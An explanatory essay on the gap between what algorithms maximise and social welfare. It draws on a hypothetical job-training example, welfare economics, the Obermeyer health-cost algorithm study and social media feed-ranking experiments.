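# Algorithmic reward and social welfare: how an algorithm's objective differs from people's welfare, and how its effects on different groups are measured

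## What an algorithm maximises and whom its decisions affect

Companies and public bodies use algorithms to make or inform decisions about who gets a loan, a job, a hospital bed or bail. Such an algorithm maximises a measurable quantity, such as correct predictions, clicks, profit or approval ratings. Economists use "social welfare" to mean how well a society is doing, judged by how well each of its members is doing. An algorithm can raise its measured quantity without raising social welfare, and may even lower it. The people it affects care about other things, such as income, health or time out of jail, and a decision that helps one of them may harm another. Research on this gap comes from welfare economics, machine learning and causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what an action changes.

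### A course with 100 places

A hypothetical employment agency has 100 places on a training course and 400 jobseekers, who fall into four groups of 100. The government pays the agency a fee for every participant who is in work after six months. The numbers below are invented.

| Group (100 people each) | In work without the course | In work with the course | Change | In work among all 400 if this group gets the places |
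|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent graduates | 70 | 75 | +5 | 155 |
| Mid-career workers | 50 | 45 | −5 | 145 |
| Long-term unemployed | 20 | 45 | +25 | 175 |
| People with health problems | 10 | 12 | +2 | 152 |

Without the course, 150 of the 400 find work. An algorithm that maximises the agency's fees gives every place to the graduates and brings in 75 fees, but adds only five jobs because 70 of those graduates would have found work anyway. If the long-term unemployed had taken the places, the agency would have earned 45 fees and 25 more people would have had a job. A lottery would also have done slightly better than the algorithm, adding 6.75 jobs on average with 25 places for each group. The course makes mid-career workers less likely to find work because it keeps them from searching, yet the agency would earn 45 fees from giving them the places, the same as from the long-term unemployed.

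Evaluations of real programmes have found losses and uneven gains of this sort. *From Average Effects to Targeted Assignment* (Mascolo, Bearth and colleagues, 2024) studied 113,329 Swiss citizens and permanent residents who became unemployed in 2014 and 2015. All four types of programme reduced employment and earnings right after the start, and basic courses, such as training in how to apply for a job, still had a negative effect in the third year. *Active labor market policies for the long-term unemployed* (Goller, Lechner and colleagues, 2021) examined records of more than 300,000 people on means-tested benefits in Germany. The programmes helped people with poor work histories more than people with good ones, and job centres did no better at filling places than random assignment would have. Neither study could use random assignment, so both compared participants with non-participants whose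 records looked similar. Differences that the records missed could therefore distort the results.

Real programmes have also used incentives like the fee. In *The Performance of Performance Standards*, Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2002) analysed a US federal programme under the Job Training Partnership Act, which gave training centres a larger budget when their trainees met targets at the end of training or within a few months. This incentive encourages cream skimming, in which centres select people who help them reach short-run targets over people with the largest expected long-run benefit. The short-run measures were weakly, and sometimes negatively, related to long-run effects. But cream skimming raised or lowered efficiency only slightly, so assuming a gap as wide as 5 against 25 jobs in a real programme would require evidence.

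Funders still pay for outcomes, because estimating what a course changed takes years, costs more and can lead to arguments about the method. Britain's Work Programme tied over 90% of its payments to outcomes, according to the Department for Work and Pensions' *Summary* (2024) of an evidence review by RAND Europe. The *Summary* lists drawbacks of such contracts, including "creaming and parking", in which providers concentrate on the jobseekers closest to the labour market.

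### Terms and notation

| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Objective, or reward | The measurable quantity that developers build or train an algorithm to maximise | Fees for participants in work after six months |
| Training metric | The score by which developers judge the algorithm on data | Share of people whose employment it predicts correctly |
| Operator | The person or organisation that deploys the algorithm and sets its objective | The agency |
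| Features X | The information about a person that goes into the algorithm | Membership of one of the four groups |
| Decision D | D = 1 if the person receives the decision, D = 0 if not | A place on the course |
| Decision rule d(X) | The probability that a person with features X receives D = 1 | 1 for graduates, 0 for everyone else |
| Operator's value M | What a person is worth to the operator's objective | One fee if the person takes the course and is in work after six months |
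| Outcome Y | What the affected person has at stake | Having a job |

The most important distinction here is between what the decision-maker cares about and what matters to the person the decision affects. In *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Kasy and Abebe (2020) call the first variable M and the second Y. For an employer, M is an applicant's productivity and Y is the applicant's income. For a court, M is whether a defendant will reoffend and Y is the number of days the defendant spends in jail. Researchers on algorithmic fairness call M "merit", which makes usefulness to the decision-maker sound like a quality of the person.

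For the employer and the applicant, M and Y are different. In the course example, both concern the same job, but the agency collects its fee whenever a participant is in work, while the participant gains only the difference between their employment with the course and without it. In causal inference, this difference is written as Y(1) − Y(0), where the potential outcomes Y(1) and Y(0) are what would happen to the same person with and without the decision. The graduates have the highest chance of work after the course, 75%, but the course raises that chance by only five percentage points.

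A job after six months is itself a proxy, a measured quantity that stands in for the one that matters. *The Political Economy of AI* (Kasy, 2024) describes employment agencies that consider using machine learning to match unemployed people to vacancies, with the aim of maximising the share of matches that end in employment. If an agency also penalises people who refuse a match, such a system might steadily place people in jobs below their qualifications, which would raise employment but lower skills and wages.

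The original papers use different letters. Kasy and Abebe write W for the decision, and *The Political Economy of AI* uses Y for the operator's value and V for a person's welfare.

### What different algorithms maximise

Supervised learning trains a predictive algorithm to make its errors as small as possible. If g(X) is the prediction of the outcome M for a person with features X, training minimises the mean of ℓ(g(X), M), where ℓ is a penalty for being wrong. For a yes-or-no prediction, the penalty is usually 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise; for a number, it is often the squared error. The aim is a low penalty on new cases, since an algorithm that has memorised old ones may fail on the next person. For predictive algorithms, the objective and the training metric are nearly the same.

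A prediction affects people only when somebody acts on it. The public employment service of Flanders has used predicted risks of long-term unemployment to decide whom its caseworkers should contact first, as *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions* (2024) describes, though nobody had shown that a high risk score identifies people whom a programme would help. Raji, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Predictions and Interventions*, find the same problem in lending, hospitals, schools and courts, where organisations adopt tools for their accuracy even though accuracy rarely translates straightforwardly into better outcomes. In the course example, even an agency that knew exactly what share of each group would be in work after the course would still give every place to the graduates.

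An algorithm for targeted decisions maximises the operator's net gain from the people it selects, which is the mean of

d(X) · (M − c),

where c is the cost of selecting one person, such as a wage. The operator cannot observe M in advance and so relies on m(X), the average of M among people with features X. The best rule from the operator's side is then to choose everyone for whom m(X) exceeds c. When places are scarce, c also covers what a place would earn if it went to somebody else. Measured in fees, m(X) is 0.75 for the graduates, 0.45 for the mid-career workers and for the long-term unemployed, and 0.12 for people with health problems. Any c between 0.45 and 0.75 fills the 100 places with graduates and nobody else. The outcome Y appears nowhere in the formula, and neither does the fate of the 300 people who get no place.

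Reinforcement learning algorithms choose a series of actions to maximise the reward that accumulates over time. Each action can change the situation in which the next one is taken, so the algorithm values an action by its immediate reward plus the reward expected from the situation it leads to. In chess, for example, most moves earn no immediate reward and matter only because they affect the chance of winning later.

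Language models first learn to predict the next word of a text. Human annotators then compare pairs of responses, and developers pool these comparisons to train the model further, often through a reward model, a second model that predicts which response people would prefer. *The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI* (Kasy, 2026) summarises the objective as a weighted combination of predicting the next word and earning high ratings under the criteria given to annotators. Some developers also train models on mathematics and coding problems with known solutions. Because training turns many people's ratings into one score, *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) treats the task as a problem of social choice, the field that studies how to combine conflicting preferences into one decision. The paper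 argues that the usual method largely sidesteps this problem.

### Two questions

For all of these systems, we can ask whose welfare the objective represents and what the algorithm changes for each group of people.

In the course example, the objective represents the agency's income, and the algorithm maximises it correctly. This is direct alignment, in which a system pursues its operator's goals. Social alignment would require it to pursue goals that take account of everyone it affects, including the jobseekers it turns away. Better engineering would not make the system socially aligned, because there is no error to fix, but a different contract might. If the government paid for each additional job instead of each participant in work, the agency would want to enrol the long-term unemployed.

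To do so it would have to know the "Change" column of the table, which no real agency can read off its files because it sees each jobseeker either with the course or without it, never both. The algorithm's records would be little help, since it sends only graduates to the course, leaving no long-term unemployed people who took it to compare with those who didn't. The records lack what statisticians call overlap, which requires that people with the same features sometimes receive the decision and sometimes don't.

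Even with good estimates of the effects, choosing between groups would still require a judgement. Most people would readily choose 25 extra jobs for the long-term unemployed over five for recent graduates. But if the course could bring either 25 jobs to graduates or 20 to people with health problems, the choice would depend on welfare weights, which are how much a small gain to one person counts relative to the same gain to another. These weights cannot be derived from data about the course.

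### Where the framing comes from

The economist Maximilian Kasy and the computer scientist Rediet Abebe posed the problem this way in a critique of research on algorithmic fairness, published in 2021, which introduced M and Y. Under the leading definitions, an algorithm was fair if it treated people of equal merit equally, whatever group they belonged to. Kasy and Abebe objected that an employer who could predict productivity perfectly and maximised profit would meet this standard by definition. They proposed to ask what an algorithm does to inequality and who gets to pick its objective. *Disaggregated Interventions to Reduce Inequality* (2021) applied their distinction to cases where the decision-maker's objective is itself a measure of inequality or social welfare.

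Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic Bias and Racial Inequality*, called on researchers to study the causal effect of automated decisions on the distribution of welfare, between and within groups. *The Political Economy of AI* (2024) starts from four premises. The first is that AI systems maximise a single measurable objective. The second is that people's objectives differ, so these systems almost always produce winners and losers. The third is that a judgement about society as a whole must weigh the gains against the losses. The fourth is that only democratic control over objectives, data and computing infrastructure can bring what algorithms maximise into line with social welfare. The last is a political thesis that does not follow from the other three. A reader could accept those three and put more faith in better contracts, taxes or ordinary regulation.

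Kasy makes the argument at book length in *The Means of Prediction* (2025). The title refers to data, computing power, expertise and energy, whose owners in practice choose the objectives. In an interview with the Stone Center (2025), a research centre at the City University of New York, Kasy reduced the matter to the question "Who gets to pick this number?" In a review, the economist David Autor (2026) called the reframing "almost self-evidently correct", but noted that Kasy does not fully settle whether the book's arguments are specific to AI or hold for concentrated corporate power in general.

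The American training centres used staff and paperwork and still faced the conflict between M and Y, which suggests that this conflict, at least, is older than AI. An algorithm makes the objective explicit, because someone must write it in a form that a computer can maximise. Outsiders could read and dispute it if the operator disclosed it.

Kasy also holds that the key conflicts over AI are between different people, not between humans and machines. The distinction between M and Y does not depend on this stronger claim. A system can also fail to pursue its operator's goals, which may harm the agency as well as the jobseekers.

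## Social welfare: weighing gains and losses across people

Giving the places on the course to the long-term unemployed would lead to 25 extra jobs, while giving them to people with health problems would lead to two. Judging which choice is better for social welfare also requires deciding who counts, what it means for each person to do well, and how to combine their gains and losses.

### Who counts

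The course example covers 400 jobseekers but leaves out the taxpayers who fund the course, the jobseekers' children, and anyone who would have filled a vacancy that a participant takes. Kasy lists larger questions about whose welfare to count, such as whether to count citizens, residents or all human beings, and whether to include future generations and animals.

Whether an AI system is socially aligned can depend on whose welfare is counted. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, describe two companies that compete through their AI systems. A system that wins market share for one company benefits that company's workers, shareholders and suppliers, so it is socially aligned within this group. It may not be socially aligned if the group also includes the rival's workers and shareholders.

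Kasy mentions hybrid measures that give some weight to the decision-maker's profits as well as to the welfare of the people affected. For the course, such a measure would need an explicit weight for the agency's fees relative to the participants' jobs.

### How well each person is doing

Economists usually equate welfare with satisfied preferences. A person faces a set of options C and chooses the option c with the highest utility u(c), a number that represents how the person ranks the options. Their welfare V is the utility of that option. Utility is therefore used both to describe what people choose and to measure what is good for them.

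Economists measure a change in a person's welfare in money as the extra unearned income that would do the person as much good. In Kasy's example, someone who is indifferent between two apples and three euros gains three euros' worth of welfare from the apples. A related measure is willingness to pay, the most that a person would give up to get something. It depends on what people own, so a jobseeker with €200 in the bank cannot offer €1,000 for a place on a course, however much it would help.

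A person's choices show how they rank options, but not whether they are better off than somebody else. The philosopher John Rawls proposed comparing people by their "primary goods", resources useful for almost any aim in life. These include health, civil and political rights, income and wealth, and the social bases of self-respect.

Sen (1979), in *Equality of What?*, objected to comparing people by goods such as income, because people need different amounts of them. Two jobseekers on the same benefits have equal incomes, but if one uses a wheelchair and has to take taxis to interviews, that person can get to fewer interviews on the same money. Sen proposed comparing capabilities, meaning what people are actually able to do and be, given their legal, social and economic constraints. Capabilities are harder to measure than income, and somebody must decide which ones matter.

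The three measures can give different results for the same decision. An agency that forces someone into a job might raise their income but go against their preferences and leave them with fewer options.

### Combining gains and losses

If V₁ is the welfare of one person, V₂ that of another, and so on for all n people who count, a social welfare function is a formula

F(V₁, …, Vₙ)

that turns these numbers into one. Utilitarians add them up. A maximin rule ranks societies by the welfare of their worst-off member. Leximin does the same but breaks ties by comparing the second worst-off, then the third, and so on.

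When a policy changes people's welfare by small amounts, the change in social welfare is

dF = ω₁ · dV₁ + … + ωₙ · dVₙ,

where dVᵢ is the gain or loss to person i, and the welfare weight ωᵢ is the rate at which F rises with that person's welfare. Researchers can also run the formula backwards and infer from an operator's decisions the weights that would justify them.

Suppose a policy gives €100 to somebody with an income of €100,000 and takes €90 from somebody with an income of €10,000. Some models in law and economics add up the money, which makes this a gain of €10. Adding implicitly gives everyone a weight of 1, so an extra euro for a billionaire counts as much as one for a starving person. With weights inversely proportional to income, the €90 loss would count nine times as much as the €100 gain, and the policy would lower social welfare.

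People who add up money often reply that a government can first make the total as large as possible and then share it out through taxes and benefits. This helps the person who lost €90 only if the government actually makes the transfer. Utilitarians also give everyone equal weight, but they add up utility instead of money. An extra euro usually adds more utility for a poor person than for a rich one, so utilitarians usually give more weight to a poor person's euro.

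Kasy describes another way to account for inequality, which is to apply a function v to each person's welfare V and average the results. If v is concave, meaning that it rises more and more slowly as V increases, a small gain counts for more when it goes to someone who has less. For example, using the logarithm of income produces the weights used above, which are inversely proportional to income.

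In the course example, let the weight of a group be the social value of one job for one of its members. Giving the places to people with health problems beats giving them to the long-term unemployed only if

2 · ω(health problems) > 25 · ω(long-term unemployed),

that is, if a job for a person with health problems counts more than 12.5 times as much.

A concern for low incomes is unlikely to produce a ratio of 12.5. Suppose, with invented figures, that a job pays €20,000 a year, and that without work a long-term unemployed person lives on €10,000 and a person with health problems on €5,000. The job doubles the first person's income and quadruples the second's, so on a logarithmic scale it counts twice as much for the person with health problems. For the ratio to reach 12.5, that person would have to live on about €3.50 a year without work. The function v(V) = −1/V, which expresses a stronger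 aversion to inequality, gives a ratio of three with the original figures, and 12.5 if the person with health problems lives on about €1,480. The case for preferring two jobs to 25 would have to rest on something other than income, such as the benefits of work for people isolated by illness.

A maximin rule applied to the groups' employment rates would nevertheless give the places to people with health problems, because that raises the lowest rate from 10% to 12%. Leximin applied to individuals can lead to the opposite choice. Some people will be out of work whoever gets the places. If being out of work is equally bad for everyone, leximin favours the choice that leaves the fewest people out of work, which is to give the places to the long-term unemployed.

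Adding up utility does not always favour the person who is worse off. Sen imagines a disabled person who gets half as much utility from any income as a "pleasure-wizard" does. The table shows €50,000 divided between them, assuming that utility is the square root of income for the pleasure-wizard and half the square root of income for the disabled person.

| Rule | Disabled person: income (utility) | Pleasure-wizard: income (utility) | Total utility |
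|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total utility | €10,000 (50) | €40,000 (200) | 250 |
| Equal incomes | €25,000 (79) | €25,000 (158) | 237 |
| Leximin | €40,000 (100) | €10,000 (100) | 200 |

Maximising total utility leaves the disabled person with less money as well as less utility from each euro. Sen does not claim that this always happens. If extra money raised the disabled person's utility more than the other person's when both had the same income, maximising the total would give the disabled person more money, but nothing guarantees this. In the course example, people with health problems similarly have the lowest chance of work and gain little from a place, so an agency that maximised the number of jobs would pass them over.

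### Harsanyi's argument for adding up

Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, told his readers to sum up the good and bad effects of an act on everyone, but never justified summing in particular, as Greaves points out in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. The economist John Harsanyi supplied an argument in 1955. It concerns lotteries, which here means any set of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and it has three premises:

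- The ranking of lotteries by how good they are overall obeys the axioms of expected utility theory. This means that some numerical utility exists whose probability-weighted average reproduces the ranking.
- Each person's ranking of lotteries, by how good they are for that person, obeys the same axioms.
- If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. This is the Pareto premise.

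Harsanyi's theorem is that overall goodness must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities,

w₁U₁ + … + wₙUₙ,

with positive weights. By the Pareto premise, two lotteries that are equally good for each person are equally good overall, so the overall value can depend only on the list of individual utilities. Now toss a coin to decide between two lotteries. Each person's expected utility lies halfway between what the two lotteries offer, and the overall value must also lie halfway. The same holds for any other mixing proportion. Only a weighted sum, plus perhaps a constant, behaves like this, and the Pareto premise makes the weights positive.

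Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights by considering what a rational person would prefer if they had an equal chance of being anyone in society. Rawls used a similar device but concluded that people in this position would choose maximin. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, report that AI researchers cite Harsanyi's theorem as a reason to align AI systems with humanity's aggregate preferences. They add that the theorem requires everyone to hold the same beliefs, which real people do not.

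Critics have also questioned the premises. If two jobseekers have equal claims to the last place on a course, giving it to either is equally good. Expected utility theory then implies that tossing a coin is no better than simply giving the place to one of them, but many people find the coin toss fairer. A defender can answer that fair treatment is part of how good an outcome is for a person, so the utilities should include it.

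The Pareto premise can conflict with valuing equality for its own sake. Suppose two people can either have a welfare of 5 each or toss a coin that gives 11 to one and 0 to the other. The coin toss gives each an expected welfare of 5.5, so it is better under the premise, even though one of them is certain to end up with 0.

The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark raised a different objection. The utilities in the theorem come from rankings of lotteries, and nothing shows that they measure amounts of well-being. If a person's utility were the square root of their well-being, adding up utilities would give priority to people with less well-being, which is not what utilitarians intended. Greaves replies that before decision theory, nobody had fixed what it meant for one gain in well-being to be twice as large as another. On this view, Harsanyi gave the phrase a precise meaning rather than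 distorting an existing one.

Greaves accepts, however, that the theorem yields only a weighted sum of these utilities. It rules out a concave function of the utilities but allows a concave function of income. It also does not determine how much a job for one person counts relative to a job for another.

### Comparing one person's welfare with another's

In the 1930s the economist Lionel Robbins argued that comparisons of utility between people have no scientific basis, because "every mind is inscrutable to every other mind". As Sen (1999) recounts in *The Possibility of Social Choice*, many economists then turned to the Pareto criterion, which approves a change only if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. This criterion cannot rank 25 jobs for the long-term unemployed above five for graduates, because moving places from graduates to the long-term unemployed would leave some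 graduates without a job.

Kenneth Arrow later proved that individual rankings alone don't provide enough information for a satisfactory social ranking. When there are at least three options, no rule based only on individual rankings can always do all of the following: produce a consistent social ranking, respect unanimous preferences, compare two options without regard to others, and avoid making one person a dictator.

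Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, answers Robbins with an everyday example. Someone who cannot use a ticket to a Mozart concert and wants to give it to a friend will ask which friend would enjoy it most. This is a comparison of gains, the only kind utilitarianism needs. Maximin needs comparisons of levels, to identify who is worst off. For both kinds of comparison, Harsanyi assumes that a single set of psychological laws connects people's circumstances and personal characteristics with their utility. We know these laws poorly and will make mistakes, especially about people from other cultures, but the possibility of mistakes does not make our judgements meaningless. Harsanyi concedes that we may be unable to settle some cases, such as whether admirers of a very esoteric form of abstract art really enjoy it or deceive themselves.

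This is a good answer to Robbins, though it works better for some comparisons than others. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that even one person's options always fit on a single scale, and argue that comparisons between people need a moral justification that utility theory cannot provide. But they too accept that one person's severe illness should outweigh the inconvenience to another of wearing a mask. Choices about jobs, health and jail often involve differences of this size. A measure based on primary goods also avoids the need to compare mental states, because it compares resources that others can observe.

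### Rights and procedures

A formula that contains only people's welfare does not account for how that welfare was produced. If the agency filled its course by reading medical records without consent, a count of jobs would not reflect the lack of consent. Libertarians reject this approach because they consider an outcome just if it results from private property, contracts and voluntary exchange, whatever its effect on welfare or inequality.

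One reply is to count the violation of a right as a loss. Korinek and Balwit consider this possible but note how hard it is to choose how much weight to give that loss. Another is to treat rights as limits and maximise social welfare only among the options that respect them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of a language model that can generate copyrighted stories. Most users might say they would enjoy this ability, but copyright holders could have a veto.

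Treating rights as limits sometimes means accepting a result that everyone likes less than an alternative. Sen proved in 1970 that if at least two people each have the final say over some personal matter, no rule can always respect both their choices and the preferences that everyone shares. Many people would accept such a result to protect consent to the use of medical records, which means they care about more than welfare.

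### Mistaken and adapted preferences

People can want things that are bad for them, so their choices, including their clicks, are imperfect evidence of their welfare. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, Harsanyi gives the example of a man with pneumonia who asks for medicine B because he wrongly believes it works better than medicine A. His informed preference should count instead, meaning the one he would have if he knew the relevant facts and made full use of them. For a drug addict, Harsanyi looks to the addict's own considered judgement about whether to quit, even if the addict lacks the willpower to act on it.

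More information does not correct every preference. Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum have argued that people adapt their wishes to what is available to them. After years of rejections, a jobseeker may stop wanting work because hoping for it has become painful. She may know all the facts, including that her chances are poor. An agency that counted only satisfied preferences would conclude that turning her away does her no harm. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that such a preference is no better informed than the one it replaced, so an AI system cannot use the idea of informed preferences to decide which of the two to serve.

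Measures based on primary goods or capabilities handle this case better, because the jobseeker's options are narrow whether or not she minds that. The drawback is that somebody else decides what is good for her. Such a measure might rate a person as worse off for caring for a parent instead of taking a job, even if she has thought it over and prefers to do so.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would rather align AI systems with norms that the affected people negotiate and that none of them can reasonably reject. They expect agreement on norms to be easier than agreement on a single scale for all consequences, which seems right for rules about privacy or harmful language. Negotiating norms helps less when places are scarce. Under any norm, 300 of the 400 jobseekers would get no place on the course, and the negotiators would have to compare what each jobseeker loses to decide whose complaint is reasonable.

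### What a partial ranking can settle

People who disagree about the weights may still agree on many decisions. *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability* (Sen, 1970) examines cases between full comparability of welfare and none at all. If everyone accepts that the weights lie within certain ranges, they can agree that one option is better than another when it ranks higher under every combination of weights in those ranges. This gives a partial ranking, which orders some pairs of options and leaves others unranked.

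For the course, let the value of a job for a long-term unemployed person be 1. Suppose everyone in the debate values a job for a person with health problems at between 1 and 5, and a job for a person in either of the other two groups at between 0.5 and 1.

| Group that gets the 100 places | Change in jobs | Weight of one job | Social value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term unemployed | +25 | 1 | 25 |
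| People with health problems | +2 | 1 to 5 | 2 to 10 |
| Recent graduates | +5 | 0.5 to 1 | 2.5 to 5 |
| Mid-career workers | −5 | 0.5 to 1 | −5 to −2.5 |

The long-term unemployed rank first for all weights in these ranges. With any positive weights, giving the places to mid-career workers is worse than leaving them unfilled. Only the order of graduates and people with health problems is still in dispute, and the 100 places can be filled without settling it.

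Korinek and Balwit say that an AI system violates social alignment if its choices contradict such a shared ranking. By this standard, critics can fault the algorithm that sends graduates to the course even if they haven't agreed on the weights. Anyone defending it on grounds of social welfare would have to claim that a job for a graduate counts more than five times as much as a job for a long-term unemployed person.

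A shared ranking ranks fewer options as the group grows, because larger groups agree on less. It also fails when the options are close. In a hypothetical choice between 25 jobs for graduates and 20 for people with health problems, the same weights would value the first option at 12.5 to 25 and the second at 20 to 100. These ranges overlap, so the weights don't settle which option is better. Korinek and Balwit would leave some open questions to operators, such as how to design a new product, and have political institutions settle the contentious ones.

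## When the reward measures the wrong thing

After an operator decides whose welfare counts, and how much, it still has to give its algorithm something to maximise. Developers have no direct record of how badly a patient needs a nurse or whether an evening online was worthwhile, so they use data they do have, such as medical bills, clicks and approval ratings, as proxies.

A proxy can understate what some people need, causing errors even in an algorithm that only makes predictions. It can also stop tracking what it is meant to measure once an algorithm acts to raise the proxy, for instance by finding posts that people click on and later regret. Researchers have documented both problems in systems with millions of users.

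### Medical costs in place of medical need

American health systems run care management programmes that give patients with complex needs extra appointments and dedicated nurses. Places are expensive, and algorithms help to choose who gets one. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one widely used algorithm of this type in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. By industry estimates at the time, such algorithms scored about 200 million people a year. The researchers had access to the algorithm's inputs, objective and scores, and to the later health records of the people it scored. Outside researchers rarely get such access.

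The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically put forward patients with risk scores above the 97th percentile. It asked doctors to consider the programme for patients above the 55th.

The score was a forecast of a patient's total medical costs in the coming year. Those costs were the algorithm's "label", developers' term for the quantity an algorithm learns to predict. The inputs came from the previous year's insurance claims and did not include race. Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar costs. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 a year and white patients $4,995.

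At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26% more than the average of 3.8 for white patients. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

The gap arose because Black patients generated lower medical costs than equally ill white patients. Among people with the same number of chronic conditions, the difference was $1,801 a year. Everyone in the sample had insurance, but poorer patients may lack transport, childcare or time off work. Obermeyer and colleagues also cite evidence of mistrust among patients and prejudice among doctors. Because Black patients received less care in the past, an accurate forecast of their spending gives them low scores, which then keep them from getting extra care.

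The researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the patients put forward automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained three new algorithms on the hospital's data, changing only the label. The table describes the 3% of patients each algorithm scored highest.

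| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

When the label is switched from total costs to chronic conditions, the patients the algorithm selects account for about four percentage points less of the costs and about four points more of the illness, while the share of them who are Black nearly doubles. A developer who compared the three labels on overall accuracy would have had little reason to worry about which one to use.

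Doctors didn't have to follow the score, but they corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if patients with the same scores had been chosen at random.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data for 3.7 million patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The company and the researchers then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, keeping the inputs and training method the same. This cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

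The 84% measures how well scores match illness, and nobody measured whether any patient became healthier. Health systems assume that the people with the greatest needs will benefit most from the programme, and the new label, which replaced cost with need, still relies on that assumption. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that finding the patients who benefit most is a causal problem. Need can be a poor guide to benefit, as it was for the jobseekers with health problems in the course example. A patient with five chronic conditions may likewise be too ill for an extra nurse to make much difference, while a patient with two might avoid a stay in hospital.

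### Engagement in place of what users value

Social media platforms rank posts by predicting what each user will do with them. In April 2023 Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for at least two minutes. A platform that sells advertising may value engagement itself, but ranking by engagement serves users only if they engage with what they want to see.

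Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested this on 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. They collected the top ten tweets from each user's engagement-based feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then answered questions about these tweets, presented in random order.

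The results are in standard deviations (SD), which measure how widely answers vary; by convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one. Compared with a feed of the latest tweets, the engagement-based feed showed tweets that expressed more anger (0.47 SD) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies (0.24 SD), and that left readers feeling worse about their opponents (0.17 SD). When asked whether they wanted to see tweets like these, users rated the engagement-based feed slightly higher overall (by 0.06 SD) but rated its political tweets lower (by 0.18 SD). Twitter's own experiments had found that the engagement-based feed made people spend more time on the platform.

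*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) reports a similar gap among young adults, who engage with low-quality content they do not endorse.

People's use of a platform can also be a misleading sign of its value. Economists often value a free service by the payment a user would demand to give it up. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* that this payment includes compensation for being left out while everyone else stays. Suppose, with invented figures, that a student would demand €50 to leave a platform alone but would pay €20 to have every student, including herself, leave. The usual method gives a benefit of €50, even though she would prefer that the platform didn't exist.

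Bursztyn and colleagues ran experiments with college students whose answers had real financial consequences. TikTok and Instagram both had positive value by the usual method, but negative value once the researchers counted the harm to non-users. An earlier version of the paper (Bursztyn and colleagues, 2023) reports that large shares of active users would prefer each platform not to exist. Students may be under unusual pressure to use these platforms because so many of their friends do. A student who would prefer that a platform did not exist may still log in every day, and a count of visits would not distinguish her from someone who loves it.

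People who quit Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before the 2020 American election felt slightly better, the opposite of what using time spent as a measure of wellbeing would predict. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments that compared them with people who quit for one week. Six weeks away improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 SD for Facebook users and 0.041 SD for Instagram users. The experiments recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, according to the magazine Reason (2025). The effects are small, and Reason read them as little evidence of harm.

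More recent experiments have kept people on the platforms and changed what they see. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid American users of X (formerly Twitter) in the summer of 2023 to use either its algorithmic feed or a chronological one, assigned at random, for about seven weeks. The study was completed by 4,965 people. Users who moved from the chronological to the algorithmic feed engaged 0.14 SD more, with no significant change in wellbeing. Their views on policy and current affairs shifted 0.12 SD towards conservative positions.

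Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on users' views. This is partly explained by the fact that the algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following afterwards. It also means that a platform infers users' tastes from behaviour that its own earlier rankings partly caused.

In a controlled experiment with about 1,500 participants, simple changes to how a feed sampled and ranked posts altered what people came to believe (*Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form*, Max Planck Institute for Human Development, 2026).

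*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of alternative ranking algorithms. The study used a browser extension to test them on the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of 9,386 people for up to six months around the 2024 American election. A control group kept the platforms' own rankings, while five other groups each had a different algorithm, designed for example to promote compassionate and well-reasoned posts or to add news from reliable sources.

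Taken together, the five algorithms reduced affective polarisation (how much warmer people feel towards their own party than towards the other) by 0.027 SD, or about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Wellbeing did not change, and users rated their experience of the platforms slightly worse, by 0.038 SD. The algorithm that added news lowered polarisation by 0.044 SD, more than any of the others, but also lowered users' ratings of their experience by 0.068 SD. Whether it was better than the original feed depends on how much weight each outcome gets.

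Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X. Stray and colleagues conclude that a less divisive feed need not conflict with the platforms' business. Stafford, in *Another algorithm is possible*, is more cautious because engagement fell on two of the three platforms. But each change was less than half a minute a day, so it is hard to argue that such feeds would ruin a platform. The extension worked only on desktop computers, and most people use social media mainly on their phones.

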